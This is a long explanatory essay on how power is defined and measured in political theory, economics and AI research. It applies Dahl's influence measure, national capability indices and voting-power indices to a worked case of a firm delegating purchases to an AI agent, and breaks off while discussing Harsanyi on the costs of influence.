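# What power is and how it is measured, in people and in AI agents

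## The distinctions a measure of power needs

In its broadest sense, power is the ability to bring about or prevent outcomes that matter. The idea belongs mainly to political theory, where writers since Hobbes have disagreed about what power consists of. Sociologists, economists and game theorists have also studied it, and artificial intelligence researchers now have their own measures. They are interested partly because people and firms that delegate work to an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal) may want to know how much power they have given it.

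Economists' standard terms for describing delegated work are "principal" and "agent". Bocconi FinTech Lab's *Agency Theory* includes Jensen and Meckling's 1976 definition of an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decision-making authority to the agent. The definition fits AI agents well enough, although they sign no contract. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent can be a human or software. The definition doesn't specify how much authority the principal delegates, or whether authority is the same as power.

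### A purchasing case

The owner of a small firm places one order a month with one of four suppliers, A, B, C or D. On her own, she buys from A. She is considering two ways of using an AI agent.

Under the first arrangement, ADVICE, the agent recommends a supplier. The owner follows the recommendation in 80% of months, whichever supplier it names, and in the other 20% she chooses A herself. Under the second, DELEGATION, the agent has a $10,000 budget and can order from A or B without her approval, but it cannot order from C or D. If it places no order, the owner buys from A.

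Although the facts of the case are fully known, which arrangement gives the agent more power depends on what "more power" means. With the budget, the agent can send an order to B without anyone's agreement. With only its advice to offer, it can never be sure of moving an order away from A, but it can bring business to C and D, which the budget does not allow. The baseline, meaning what would have happened without the agent, is the same in both arrangements, with A getting the order every month.

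### Amount and scope

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that to say one party has power over another is "not very interesting, informative, or even accurate". A fuller statement gives the power's base, means, scope and amount. The base is whatever the party can draw on, such as an American president's veto or the jobs he can hand out. The means is how the party uses that base, for instance through a threat or a promise. The scope is the set of responses the party can affect, such as passing or killing a bill. The amount is the probability of getting a response, such as a nine in ten chance that the Senate will let a veto stand if the president promises a judgeship to five key senators.

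In the purchasing case, the base under DELEGATION is the budget and the permission to spend it, and the means is placing an order. Under ADVICE, the base is the owner's readiness to listen, and the means is a recommendation. Dahl held that we can judge who has more power from base and means only so far as we can infer from them what responses a party can get. He also held that no one can state an amount of power without also stating its means and scope.

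This makes comparison hard, as Dahl illustrated with an example. He could almost always get ten students to take an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl knew of no valid way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. He therefore thought it arbitrary to say whether he or the police had more power, unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable.

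The two arrangements in the purchasing case are easier to compare, because both involve one owner, one monthly decision and the same four suppliers, so their outcomes are of the same kind. But the agent has wider scope under ADVICE and a more certain effect under DELEGATION, so someone still has to decide how to weigh scope against certainty.

### Power to and power over

Under DELEGATION, the agent can have goods sent from B without getting the owner to do anything. Under ADVICE, it can achieve things only by getting her to act. Political theorists would call the first a power to do something, and would say the second involves power over someone.

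The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the two ideas to separate sources. Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, which is power to. The sociologist Max Weber described it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", which is power over. Dahl's definition, that A has power over B so far as A gets B to do what B would not otherwise do, is also power over. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, points out that Hobbes is a source for both traditions. Eleven years before *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that power is simply the excess of one man's power over another's, since equal powers opposed destroy each other. His two definitions lead to very different measurements. A person alone on an island has a good deal of power under the first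 but none under the second, because there is nobody whose power hers could exceed.

Theorists disagree about whether "power over" reduces to "power to", or the reverse. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, argues that power over someone is always a power to get some result from them, and that a "power over" that did not enable its holder to do anything would not be power. Others, including Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg, regard the two as different concepts that no single account should merge. The political theorist Pansardi, as summarised in *Conversation analysis and power*, argues that both terms refer to the same social facts, in which somebody's incentives change and somebody obtains an outcome.

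Parietti's order of explanation has a clear advantage for measurement. One can list the outcomes an agent can bring about, then ask separately which of them come about through another person's choices. Starting from power over would make the order to B under DELEGATION hard to classify, since the owner's own behaviour may barely be involved.

Abizadeh also distinguishes power over others from power despite their resistance, a distinction people often miss. In his analysis, an agent's social power is its capacity, within a given social structure, to bring about outcomes with the assistance of some parties and despite the resistance of others. Either group may be empty. Under ADVICE, the agent can get an order placed with C only with the owner's assistance, so it could not do so if she opposed C. Under DELEGATION, it can order from B even in a month when she would have preferred A, as long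 as she leaves the permission in place. It still needs some assistance, because B must be willing to sell.

Having power over someone doesn't necessarily harm them. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes at first built harm into the definition by requiring that A's power over B work against B's interests. By 2005 he had given this up. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* cites Lukes's counterexamples of seat belts, teaching and parenting. An agent that steers the owner towards a cheaper supplier has power over her purchasing and benefits her by using it. A measure of power should separate how much power the agent has from whether she is better off, because otherwise it could not be used to study how the two are related.

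### Having power and using it

Suppose that under DELEGATION the agent orders from A for a year, and the invoices look exactly as they did before the owner had an agent. Has anyone gained or lost power?

Most recent writers would say that someone can have power without using it. Lukes came to describe power as a potentiality that its holder may never realise, and Parietti reports that the mistake of finding power only where someone visibly uses it is called the "exercise fallacy". Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, gives the example of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill could decline to use this power, but he still had it because he could not get rid of it without changing the law.

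Abizadeh gives the stranger case of a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. Abizadeh counts this as an enviable kind of power. He is responding to Brian Barry and Keith Dowding, who would distinguish people who do well by exercising power from those who merely benefit from what others do. Dowding calls the position of people who benefit passively from social structures "systematic luck".

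Barry and Dowding are right that an agent can get what it wants without having power, and any measure must respect this. Suppose an AI agent has no budget and no one listening to it, and its goal happens to favour supplier A. Its goal succeeds every month, but it has no power, because the owner was going to buy from A anyway. The godfather's case is different, because if he had wished for something else, his henchmen would have done that instead. Abizadeh's own test distinguishes the two cases by whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Under DELEGATION, if the agent's goal favoured B, B would get the order. The agent that nobody listens to fails the test for every supplier except A. One can apply the test without knowing the agent's goal, since it depends on what would happen under each goal the agent might have.

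The same test rules out some effects that look like power. Suppose a man takes out his wallet to give alms and a thief robs him. He helped cause the robbery, but he did not exercise power, because he did not want to be robbed. Likewise, if an agent's garbled message leads the owner to order from D by mistake, the agent has changed the outcome but has not shown that it could get an order placed with D when its goal called for one.

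A record of what happened therefore measures the use of power at best. Political scientists learned this in a long dispute over who ran New Haven. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl judged people most influential if they successfully initiated proposals on urban redevelopment, public schooling and party nominations, and he found that these people differed from one area to the next. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this measure misses anyone who can keep a proposal from coming up at all. Baldwin argues that the critics had attacked one of six working measures in the book and had left Dahl's abstract concept of power untouched. That seems right as a defence of Dahl, but it also shows that a measure based on a sound concept can still miss cases the concept covers.

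### Authority and control

Under ADVICE, the owner still has the right to decide on paper. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. Their examples of people who have formal authority without much real authority include shareholders who have little control over their board and top executives who rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

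They explain the gap by who knows what. A principal and an agent must choose among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. The principal learns how good each project is with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she accepts its proposal, since picking blindly could land her with something much worse and the two parties' aims overlap at least in part. The agent's favourite therefore prevails on the agent's say-so with probability

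(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If an owner looks into the suppliers in one month out of five (*E* = 0.2) and the agent always knows the market (*e* = 1), the probability is 0.8, the same as under ADVICE. If the owner also hands over the formal right, she can no longer overrule an informed agent, and the probability rises to *e*, which is 1 here. On this model, delegation gives the agent more say over any fixed list of projects. In the purchasing case, however, the owner who delegates also cuts the list from four suppliers to two.

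Aghion and Tirole argue that overload and urgency can raise an agent's real authority while its formal position stays the same. An overloaded principal has little time to study each matter. An owner with a single agent might check its recommendation every fifth month. With forty agents and a deadline, she may check almost none, and their advice would then work much like delegation, although no one had decided to delegate.

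Fama and Jensen (1983) separate initiating and implementing a decision from ratifying and monitoring it. Under ADVICE, the agent initiates a decision, and the owner ratifies and implements it. Under DELEGATION, the agent initiates and implements the decision, no one ratifies it, and the owner only monitors.

Power is broader than either authority or control. Suppose the agent under ADVICE also has the password to the ordering system. It has no authority to place an order and currently controls none. But it could place one with D tonight, so it has power on any view that treats power as a capacity. Dahl used "power", "influence", "control" and "authority" interchangeably but granted that other purposes call for keeping them apart, and deciding what access to give an AI agent is surely one of those purposes.

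### States, actions, rewards and bits

The measures that come from AI research and information theory rest on six further terms, and the purchasing case can illustrate them all.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. For example, it is the first of the month, stock is low and no order is out. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as recommending C. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, such as recommending B if B is cheaper than A and otherwise recommending A. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how well it meets a goal, such as 1 if B has this month's order and 0 if anyone else has it. Replacing one reward function with another changes the goal without changing the world.

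*Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, a reward of 1 is worth 1 today, 0.9 next month and 0.81 the month after. A reward of 1 every month forever, starting today, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With a factor of 0.5, the same rewards add up to only 2. An agent with a low factor gains little from being able to affect the distant future, so the factor can change how much power a measure assigns to it.

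A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Learning which of four equally likely suppliers got the order takes two bits. If supplier A was certain to get it, learning that it did provides zero bits. If one supplier had a 0.8 probability of getting the order and another had 0.2, learning which one got it provides about 0.72 bits on average, less than one bit because a guess would usually have been right.

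### Four views of power

The answer to the owner's question depends on which of four competing views of power one takes. The first view is that power is the resources a party holds that can serve many purposes, such as money, computing power, votes or access rights. The second is that power is influence, the difference one party makes to what another does. The third is that power is the range of outcomes a party can reach, which two measures from AI research, POWER and empowerment, are meant to quantify. The fourth, which is closest to Weber's phrase about resistance, is that a party has power to the extent that it can secure an outcome whatever anyone else wants or does.

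## Power as resources held

The view that equates power with resources is the easiest of the four to quantify, because one can compare two parties' power by counting the resources each holds.

Counting a country's resources lets historians use its power to explain events without circular reasoning. If they call a country powerful because it won a war, they can't then use its power to explain the victory. They avoid this problem by counting the factories and ships it had the year before. The online chapter *The Balance of Power and War* contrasts balance-of-power theory, which predicts that parity between states promotes peace, with power transition theory, which predicts trouble when a rising state is dissatisfied with an order that a dominant state has shaped. Testing either theory requires a way to measure, before any war breaks out, which states are equal in power and which are rising.

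Holdings are also easier to compare than effects. Dahl found no valid way to put his power over his students and the police's power over parked cars on a single scale, but bank balances can be compared directly, both between people and from year to year. Similarly, the owner of an AI agent can read its budget and permissions before she switches it on, but she would need months of use to learn how often she follows its advice.

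### Counting what states hold

The most widely used count of this kind is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes with the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a dataset of yearly figures for states from 1816 to 2022. The dataset covers six things: how many people a state has, how many of them live in cities, how much iron and steel it makes, how much energy it uses, how many soldiers it has and what it spends on its armed forces. For each of the six, the project adds up the world total for the year and works out every state's share of it. A state's score is the plain average of its six shares:

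CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6.

In a hypothetical world of two states, North and South, North has 20% of the people, 30% of the city-dwellers, 50% of the iron and steel, 50% of the energy use, 30% of the soldiers and 60% of the military spending. These six shares average 40%, so North scores 0.40. South has the rest and scores 0.60.

A state would score 1 only if it had all the people, soldiers and steel in the world. The highest scores in the data belong to the United States in 1945, according to *cow_nmc*, a documentation page for the research software peacesciencer.

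A simple average is easy to inspect, but it is sensitive to bad data. The Correlates of War Project once mistyped its figure for Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15,200 instead of 1,004. Correcting the error cut Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05.

The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) defines power as a nation's ability "to exercise and resist influence" and treats material capabilities, which the index measures, as only one of several things that power depends on. The project left out geography because a coastline or a mountain range matters differently against different opponents. It left out political institutions and the competence of officials because these affect how efficiently a state uses its capabilities and are not capabilities themselves. The project also acknowledges that its comparisons assume, sometimes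 questionably, that equal amounts of an indicator contribute equally to capability wherever they are found.

### Subtracting what a country needs for itself

North's CINC score would rise if it gained ten million more people, even if none of them produced anything. In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that gross figures such as population and GDP are misleading for reasons like this, and that a better measure would subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A country with a large, poor population has to feed its people before its government can spend much on competing with a rival. Beckley argues that net measures reveal weaknesses in countries such as China that gross figures hide.

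Historical records of such costs are thin, so Beckley uses a stand-in. He multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head:

net resources ≈ GDP × (GDP / population) = GDP² / population.

Suppose North has 20 million people, South has 80 million, and each has a GDP of $1 trillion. GDP per head is then $50,000 in North and $12,500 in South. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for North and 1.25 × 10¹⁶ for South, so North is four times as powerful by this measure. CINC, which also measures power as resources, had South ahead by three to two.

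Multiplying GDP by GDP per head is only a rough substitute for subtracting subsistence costs from GDP. If it costs $1,000 a year to keep each person alive, North has $980 billion left and South has $920 billion, so the two are nearly equal. The fourfold gap is justified only if GDP per head reflects much more than the cost of food.

Beckley's earlier work, described in The Wilson Quarterly (2010), gives a good reason to include GDP per head in a measure of military strength. He argued that economic development brings technology, infrastructure and human capital, and that a poor country without these can spend heavily on its army and still be no match for a rich one. Other scholars had credited democracy or Western culture with making armies effective. When Beckley held GDP per head constant, those factors no longer explained differences in military power, and democracy seemed to weaken countries.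 His argument doesn't settle whether a measure should multiply by GDP per head once or give it a larger or smaller weight.

### Predicting who wins

If power is the resources a side holds, the side with more resources should usually get its way. Researchers commonly test this with the capability ratio, which is one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both sides' scores. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarised disputes end.

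That is a poor result for the standard measure, though it is less damaging to the resource view than it looks. Carroll and Kenkel went back to the same underlying data and used machine learning to find the combination of figures that best predicts outcomes. Their score did better than the ratio by an order of magnitude, or roughly ten times. The raw counts must therefore contain information about who will win, and much of the fault lies in the recipe that turns six counts into an average and then a ratio. (Ten times a very small improvement over guessing may still be modest, of course.)

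The choice of score also affects what researchers conclude about war. Carroll and Kenkel reran a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues with the new score. Contrary to the original study, they found that conflict is always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits holds most of the power. They then used the new score in 18 other analyses of pairs of states, and it usually improved the models' fit, including on data not used to fit the models.

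However, the algorithm learned from past disputes how much each holding matters in a militarised dispute, so the new score is no longer a plain count of what a state holds. There is no reason to expect the same weights to work for a trade negotiation or a vote at the United Nations.

Beckley's product accounts for some cases that gross counts get wrong. China had many times Britain's population in 1839 but lost the Opium War that began that year, as one would expect if poverty uses up most of a large country's resources. His product doesn't account for the Vietnam War, which the far richer side lost. The Wilson Quarterly reports that Beckley regards that war as an exception.

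### How resources come and go

The most obvious way to gain power on this view is to accumulate resources. A state does this when it builds steelworks or its population grows, and a person does it by saving money. An AI agent might be paid for its work, or keep part of the money it handles.

Seizing resources is quicker, but whether it adds power depends on whether the measure is gross or net. Suppose North conquers South without damage to either. North's CINC score rises from 0.40 to 1 because it now holds all the resources. Its GDP doubles to $2 trillion, but its population is now 100 million, so its GDP per head falls to $20,000. Beckley's net measure, which multiplies GDP by GDP per head, therefore falls by a fifth, from 5 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁶.

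Resources can also run out or lose their value. Ships rust, weapons become obsolete, and an unused hour of computing time is gone when the hour ends. An agent that spends $6,000 of a $10,000 budget has $4,000 left. But votes and passwords can be reused, so a shareholder who votes today can vote again next year.

A party can lose the use of a resource it still owns. A bank can freeze an account, and an enemy fleet can blockade a port. An AI agent is especially exposed to this, since the owner can usually cancel its payment card or change a password in a minute.

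When power is measured by shares, a party can also lose power while its holdings stay the same. If a third state joined North and South and raised the world total of each of the six components by a quarter, North's score would fall from 0.40 to 0.32.

### Turning resources into results

Holsti (1964), in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, uses a bank robbery to show what a count of resources leaves out. A man walks into a bank and demands money. The clerk sees that he has no weapon and refuses. He comes back with a pistol, and she hands over the money. The pistol is a resource, and it made the difference, but having it is not the same as getting the money. Holsti then supposes that the pistol is a toy and the clerk thinks it is real. She still hands over the money, so the robber gets what he wants without having a real weapon.

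Resources can also go unused, or be used for something else. Holsti takes a list from Dahl's study of New Haven of things that help people influence public decisions, including money, information, time, allies and control over jobs. Someone who uses all of these in politics will probably have influence there, but someone who uses the same resources to invent a mousetrap probably won't. Holsti concludes that scholars who compare countries' coal output and growth rates are measuring only the base of power, and that a capability "is always the capability to do something".

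David Baldwin's version of the objection starts from that last point. He argues that a thing is a power resource only for getting particular people to do particular things, so a holding that is decisive in one dispute may be useless in the next. A navy can blockade an island, but it is of little help in persuading a landlocked neighbour to lower its tariffs. If Baldwin is right, adding up a country's resources without saying what they are for is a mistake that better data won't correct.

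What a party gives up by using its resources one way rather than another also matters. Baldwin faults Steven Lukes for leaving out the economist John Harsanyi's work on these opportunity costs of power. Two firms may each have $10,000 and be able to win a contract, but one needs to spend $500 and the other needs to spend all of it. Their holdings are equal, but the second firm would have no money left for anything else that month.

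Net measures solve part of this problem. Some apparent failures to convert resources into results are counting mistakes, because the resources were never free for use. A large country that spends nearly all its income on feeding itself can lose to a small rich one because it has little to spare, not because it mismanages its strength. Beckley's result on democracy and culture suggests that some of what people call skill in using resources is actually wealth.

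The rest of the objection stands, because subtracting costs doesn't show which opponents the remaining resources will work against. How much this matters depends on the resource. Money can buy most other things, so the amount someone holds is a fair guide to what they could do in many different disputes. Specialised holdings are a much worse guide. Votes are the clearest example, because the rules for turning them into results are written down, so one can calculate exactly how far holdings and power diverge.

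### Votes held and votes that matter

Three shareholders own a company. Ines has 50 votes, Joel has 49 and Kim has 1, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. If power is measured by votes held, Joel has almost as much power as Ines and 49 times as much as Kim.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a different calculation in 1954, which Riker (1964) explains in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*. Voters join a motion one at a time, and the pivotal voter is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which that voter is pivotal. For *n* voters there are *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so for three voters there are six.

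| Order of joining | Running total | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, Joel, Kim | 50, 99, 100 | Joel |
| Ines, Kim, Joel | 50, 51, 100 | Kim |
| Joel, Ines, Kim | 49, 99, 100 | Ines |
| Joel, Kim, Ines | 49, 50, 100 | Ines |
| Kim, Ines, Joel | 1, 51, 100 | Ines |
| Kim, Joel, Ines | 1, 50, 100 | Ines |

Ines is pivotal in four orders out of six, Joel in one and Kim in one, so their Shapley-Shubik shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Joel's 49 votes give him the same power as Kim's single vote, because either of them can form a majority with Ines and neither can form one without her.

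The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed an index that ignores the order in which voters join. One lists every group of voters that can pass a motion and counts how often each voter is critical, meaning that the motion would fail if that voter left the group. Here the winning groups are Ines and Joel (99 votes), Ines and Kim (51), and all three (100). Both members of each pair are critical. In the group of three, only Ines is critical, because the motion would still pass if either Joel or Kim left. Ines is critical three times, Joel once and Kim once. Dividing by the total of five gives shares of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

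The two indices differ because Ines joins last in two of the six orders. Shapley and Shubik count her as pivotal in each of those orders, while Banzhaf counts the group of three once. Which index is better depends on the kind of vote. Riker suggests that the pivotal place is attractive because the last person to join a winning coalition can control how it divides the winnings, so the Shapley-Shubik index suits bargaining over a prize. Banzhaf's suits people who vote separately. If the other two voters each decide by tossing a coin, Ines's vote decides the result with probability 3/4, and Joel's and Kim's each do so with probability 1/4, the same 3 to 1 to 1 ratio as the Banzhaf index.

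Small changes in holdings or rules can have large effects on both indices. If Ines buys Kim's one share, she has 51 votes and all the power, and Joel has no power even though he still has 49 votes. If instead the company raises the threshold to 67 votes, Ines and Joel need each other's votes, so each has half the power and Kim has none.

Critics object that neither index considers what the voters want. Suppose Kim always agrees with Ines. The two of them pass whatever they like, and Joel never affects a result, yet both indices give Joel the same share of power as Kim. Anyone who used the indices to forecast the company's decisions would make mistakes.

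Defenders can answer that the indices describe what the rules give each voter before anyone knows what the motions will be, which is what someone drafting the company's charter needs to know. It also matters why Kim votes with Ines. If Kim agrees with her, Kim could still change her mind and block a motion that Joel opposed, so she has the power the indices assign to her but doesn't use it against Ines. If Kim has signed over her vote, she no longer has that power, and the indices should be calculated with Ines holding 51 votes. The indices seem sound as a description of the charter. They were never much use as forecasts, and Riker notes that Shapley and Shubik's definition covers only systems in which voting alone determines the outcome.

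### What an AI agent can direct

Kim's signed-over vote raises a problem that affects every count of an AI agent's resources, because an AI agent ordinarily owns nothing in law. Counting only what an agent owns would give it zero power, even if it controlled a bank's payment system. It is more sensible to count what an agent can direct, meaning what it can put to a use it chooses without someone else's approval.

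In the purchasing case, the agent directs $0 under ADVICE and $10,000 under DELEGATION. Under DELEGATION, the owner still owns the $10,000 and can direct it too, so adding their amounts together gives $20,000 when only $10,000 exists. To avoid counting the money twice, one has to say who prevails if both try to use it. The owner prevails until the agent has placed an order, because she can withdraw the budget. Once the supplier has been paid, withdrawing the budget no longer gets the money back.

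Permission and ability can also differ. For example, if the agent under ADVICE happens to have the ordering password and the system accepts orders of up to $50,000, the agent has authority to direct $0 but is able to direct $50,000. An owner can use the first figure to see what she has allowed and the second to see what could go wrong.

Money and computing power are useful for most ends, which is why some researchers expect agents with very different goals to seek them. Restrictions on how money can be spent make it less useful as a general resource. The agent can spend its $10,000 only with supplier A or B. It would have more options if it could choose any supplier, even though it would still have $10,000.

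An agent's computing power should be counted as the processor time it can assign to jobs of its own choosing. If it can launch 100 hours of computation a month on any program it writes, it directs 100 hours a month, however large the machine it runs on. An agent may run on thousands of processors without controlling what any of them does, in which case they are resources of the company that operates it.

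Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, don't add up the way dollars do. A second key to the same account gives no further access, though it still works if the owner cancels the first. A key's value is the value of whatever it opens, so counting both the key and the account counts the same resource twice. Credentials are also unusual because an agent can share one and still have it.

The number of running copies is perhaps the most misleading figure. Ten copies with a budget of $10,000 each can spend $100,000 in total, but ten copies that share one $10,000 budget can spend only $10,000. More copies can still get more work done if there is enough computing power to run them, so counting both the copies and the processors they use counts the same resource twice.

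Copies of an AI system that act together can gain power without gaining resources. Suppose Joel and Kim, from the three-shareholder example, each let an AI agent vote their stock. If the two agents decide independently, each has a Shapley-Shubik share of power of 1/6, or 1/3 together. If they are copies of one system that always vote alike, they form a block of 50 votes facing Ines's 50. Neither side can then pass a motion without the other, so each has a share of 1/2. The block's Banzhaf share also rises, from 2/5 to 1/2, though Joel and Kim own the same stock as before and the agents own none.

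The agent has more power in DELEGATION than in ADVICE if we count the resources it can direct, which are $10,000 in the first case and nothing in the second. This count is correct for the budget, but it leaves out everything the agent achieves by advice, including the orders it can bring to C and D, because the owner keeps the money until she spends it.

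## Power as influence over what others do

If power is influence, a party's power is how much its actions change what other people do, regardless of what the party holds. This definition therefore includes the influence an agent has by giving advice.

The standard form of this view is Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A's power over B depends on how far A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who directs the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because most of them would otherwise have gone straight.

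Defining power as influence over what others do is attractive mainly because it captures what people usually want to know when they ask about power. The definition also handles Holsti's bank robber example easily. The clerk hands over the money whether the pistol is real or a toy, so the robber has the same influence over her in both cases, though his resources differ.

### The difference an action makes

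To measure the amount of power, Dahl used the difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A takes a certain action, and p₂ is the probability of the same response if A does not take it. Suppose the Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president appeals for it on television, and with probability 0.1 if he doesn't. His appeal then has an M of 0.3.

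Dahl's other example is a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays the same, M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98. The base of Dahl's power is his right to fail Jones, the means is the threat, and the scope is Jones's holiday reading.

An M of zero means that the action makes no difference, but M can also be negative. Dahl describes a son who would have stayed home, but goes swimming when his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. Riker points out that this is still a way of influencing someone, since a father who knows how his son reacts can get what he wants by asking for the opposite.

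### Amount against scope in the purchasing case

In the purchasing case, the baseline is that the agent does nothing and supplier A gets the order. Dahl allows the parties to a power relation to be groups or offices, so we can treat the firm as the respondent and where it places the month's order as its response. The table shows M for the agent's attempt to send the order to each supplier.

| Order goes to | M under ADVICE | M under DELEGATION |
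|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| B | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| C | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| D | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

ADVICE therefore has the wider scope but the smaller amount of power. Its scope is wider even by the most cautious test Dahl considers, which requires the wider scope to contain everything in the narrower one and at least one thing more. Dahl had no way to weigh scope against amount, so his method can't rank the two arrangements.

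One could rank the two arrangements by reducing each column to a single number. DELEGATION ranks higher on the largest M, by 1 to 0.8, but ADVICE ranks higher on the average over the four suppliers, by 0.6 to 0.25. The choice of measure should depend on the owner's concern. If she suspects that B is trying to corrupt her agent, only the row for B matters, and DELEGATION is more dangerous. If any of the suppliers might try it, the average is more relevant.

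The zeros for A mean only that the agent can't win A an order it wouldn't have had anyway. The agent can still take A's order away, so A would be unwise to ignore it. If the response being measured is "A loses the order", M is 0.8 under ADVICE and 1 under DELEGATION.

### Ranking the senators

Dahl applied the idea to the US Senate with James March and Nasatir. They ranked the 34 senators who had served continuously from early 1946 to late 1954 by their influence over Senate votes, first on foreign policy and then on taxes and the economy.

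In principle, a senator has two amounts of power over a bill. One is how much he raises its chance of passing by working for it, and the other is how much he lowers that chance by working against it. Both are measured from the chance that the bill passes if he does nothing, so that chance cancels when the two are added. The sum is the probability that the Senate passes a bill he works for minus the probability that it passes a bill he works against.

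The three researchers compared senators in pairs. They ranked Senator George above Senator Knowland, for example, if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill when George favoured it and Knowland opposed it than when their positions were reversed. Of the 561 possible pairs, they tabulated 158 for foreign policy and 206 for taxes and the economy.

Dahl found the results roughly consistent with what people already knew about the Senate. They also show why a statement about power needs to specify its scope. Senator Millikin, a long-serving member of the Finance Committee, was in the top group on taxes and the bottom group on foreign policy. Senator Green, who had sat for years on the Foreign Relations Committee, had the opposite rankings. Only George, Hoey and Maybank were in the top group on both.

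But nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote, so the researchers had to use each man's vote as evidence of which side he had worked for. Dahl saw that this was a serious problem.

### Followers who look like leaders

A senator might have no opinions and always vote the way he expects the majority to vote. If he guesses perfectly, every bill he votes for passes and every bill he votes against fails. His score is then 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible, though he has never changed anyone's vote. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon.

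The satellite, who copies one powerful colleague, is a special case. Dahl illustrated it by supposing that Hoey always followed George, though he stressed that he had no evidence of this. Hoey would then rank as high as George without influencing anyone. So one of the three senators in the top group on both subjects might be there only because he copied a colleague, and the voting record can't show whether he did.

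Timing can show that some people who seem to lead are following. Dahl describes a company president whose officials always adopt his new policies at once. An investigation then finds that every policy first came to him from the head of the sales department. A record of who took each position first would identify the sales chief as the person whose influence should be studied.

Timing doesn't help when both parties are responding to something else. Suppose the owner checks prices herself, and supplier B offers a discount in half the months. The agent recommends B in those months and A in the others, and the owner buys from whichever is cheaper. In the records, B gets the order every time the agent recommends it and never otherwise, so M appears to be 1. M is actually 0, because she would have placed the same orders with the agent switched off. She could find this out by tossing a coin each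 month and switching the agent off whenever it came up heads.

Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation, but his definition depends on what B would "otherwise do", which correlations alone can't show. He ended his article with a dialogue in which a sceptic proposes giving up the general concept, since researchers only ever measure rough substitutes for it. The other speaker replies that we need the concept to tell what is wrong with the substitutes. The Senate study supports this reply, because M shows exactly which observations were missing.

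### Reactions before anyone acts

People often adjust their behavior to what they expect others to do. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Such adjustments can mislead an observer in two ways.

The first is to credit someone with influence he doesn't have. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of a president who sends Congress only bills that most members will like. Congress passes them all, but that hardly shows he has power over Congress.

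An observer can also miss real influence. Suppose supplier A hears that the firm has a new purchasing agent and cuts its prices by 5% before the agent has recommended anything. The agent has taken no action, so there is nothing for M to compare, yet A's prices are lower because of the agent.

Dahl revised his definition in 1976 to deal with cases like this. According to Baldwin, he was responding to a book by his former student Jack Nagel, and the new version made A's preferences, rather than A's actions, the source of the change in B's behaviour. Görlach and Motz (2023), in *A Generalized Measure of Bargaining Power, with an Application to EU Law-Making*, use the same principle to measure a player's influence by how much the outcome changes when the player's preferences change. They show that in two-player games their measure is the only function with a certain set of desirable properties.

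This version, which resembles Abizadeh's test, handles the difficult cases better. If the chameleon had wanted something different, the Senate would have voted the same way, so he has no influence. If A cut its prices because it knew the agent looked for bargains, the agent has some influence. But preferences are harder to observe than actions, and nobody can rerun a vote with a senator who wants something else. An owner can rewrite an AI agent's instructions and run it again on the same month's quotes, though she would still have to exclude or account for her own reactions and those of her suppliers.

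### What influence costs

M doesn't include what either party has to give up. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that a measure of power by its effects should also include the cost to A of trying to influence B and the cost to B of refusing. Harsanyi called the cost to B the strength of A's power.

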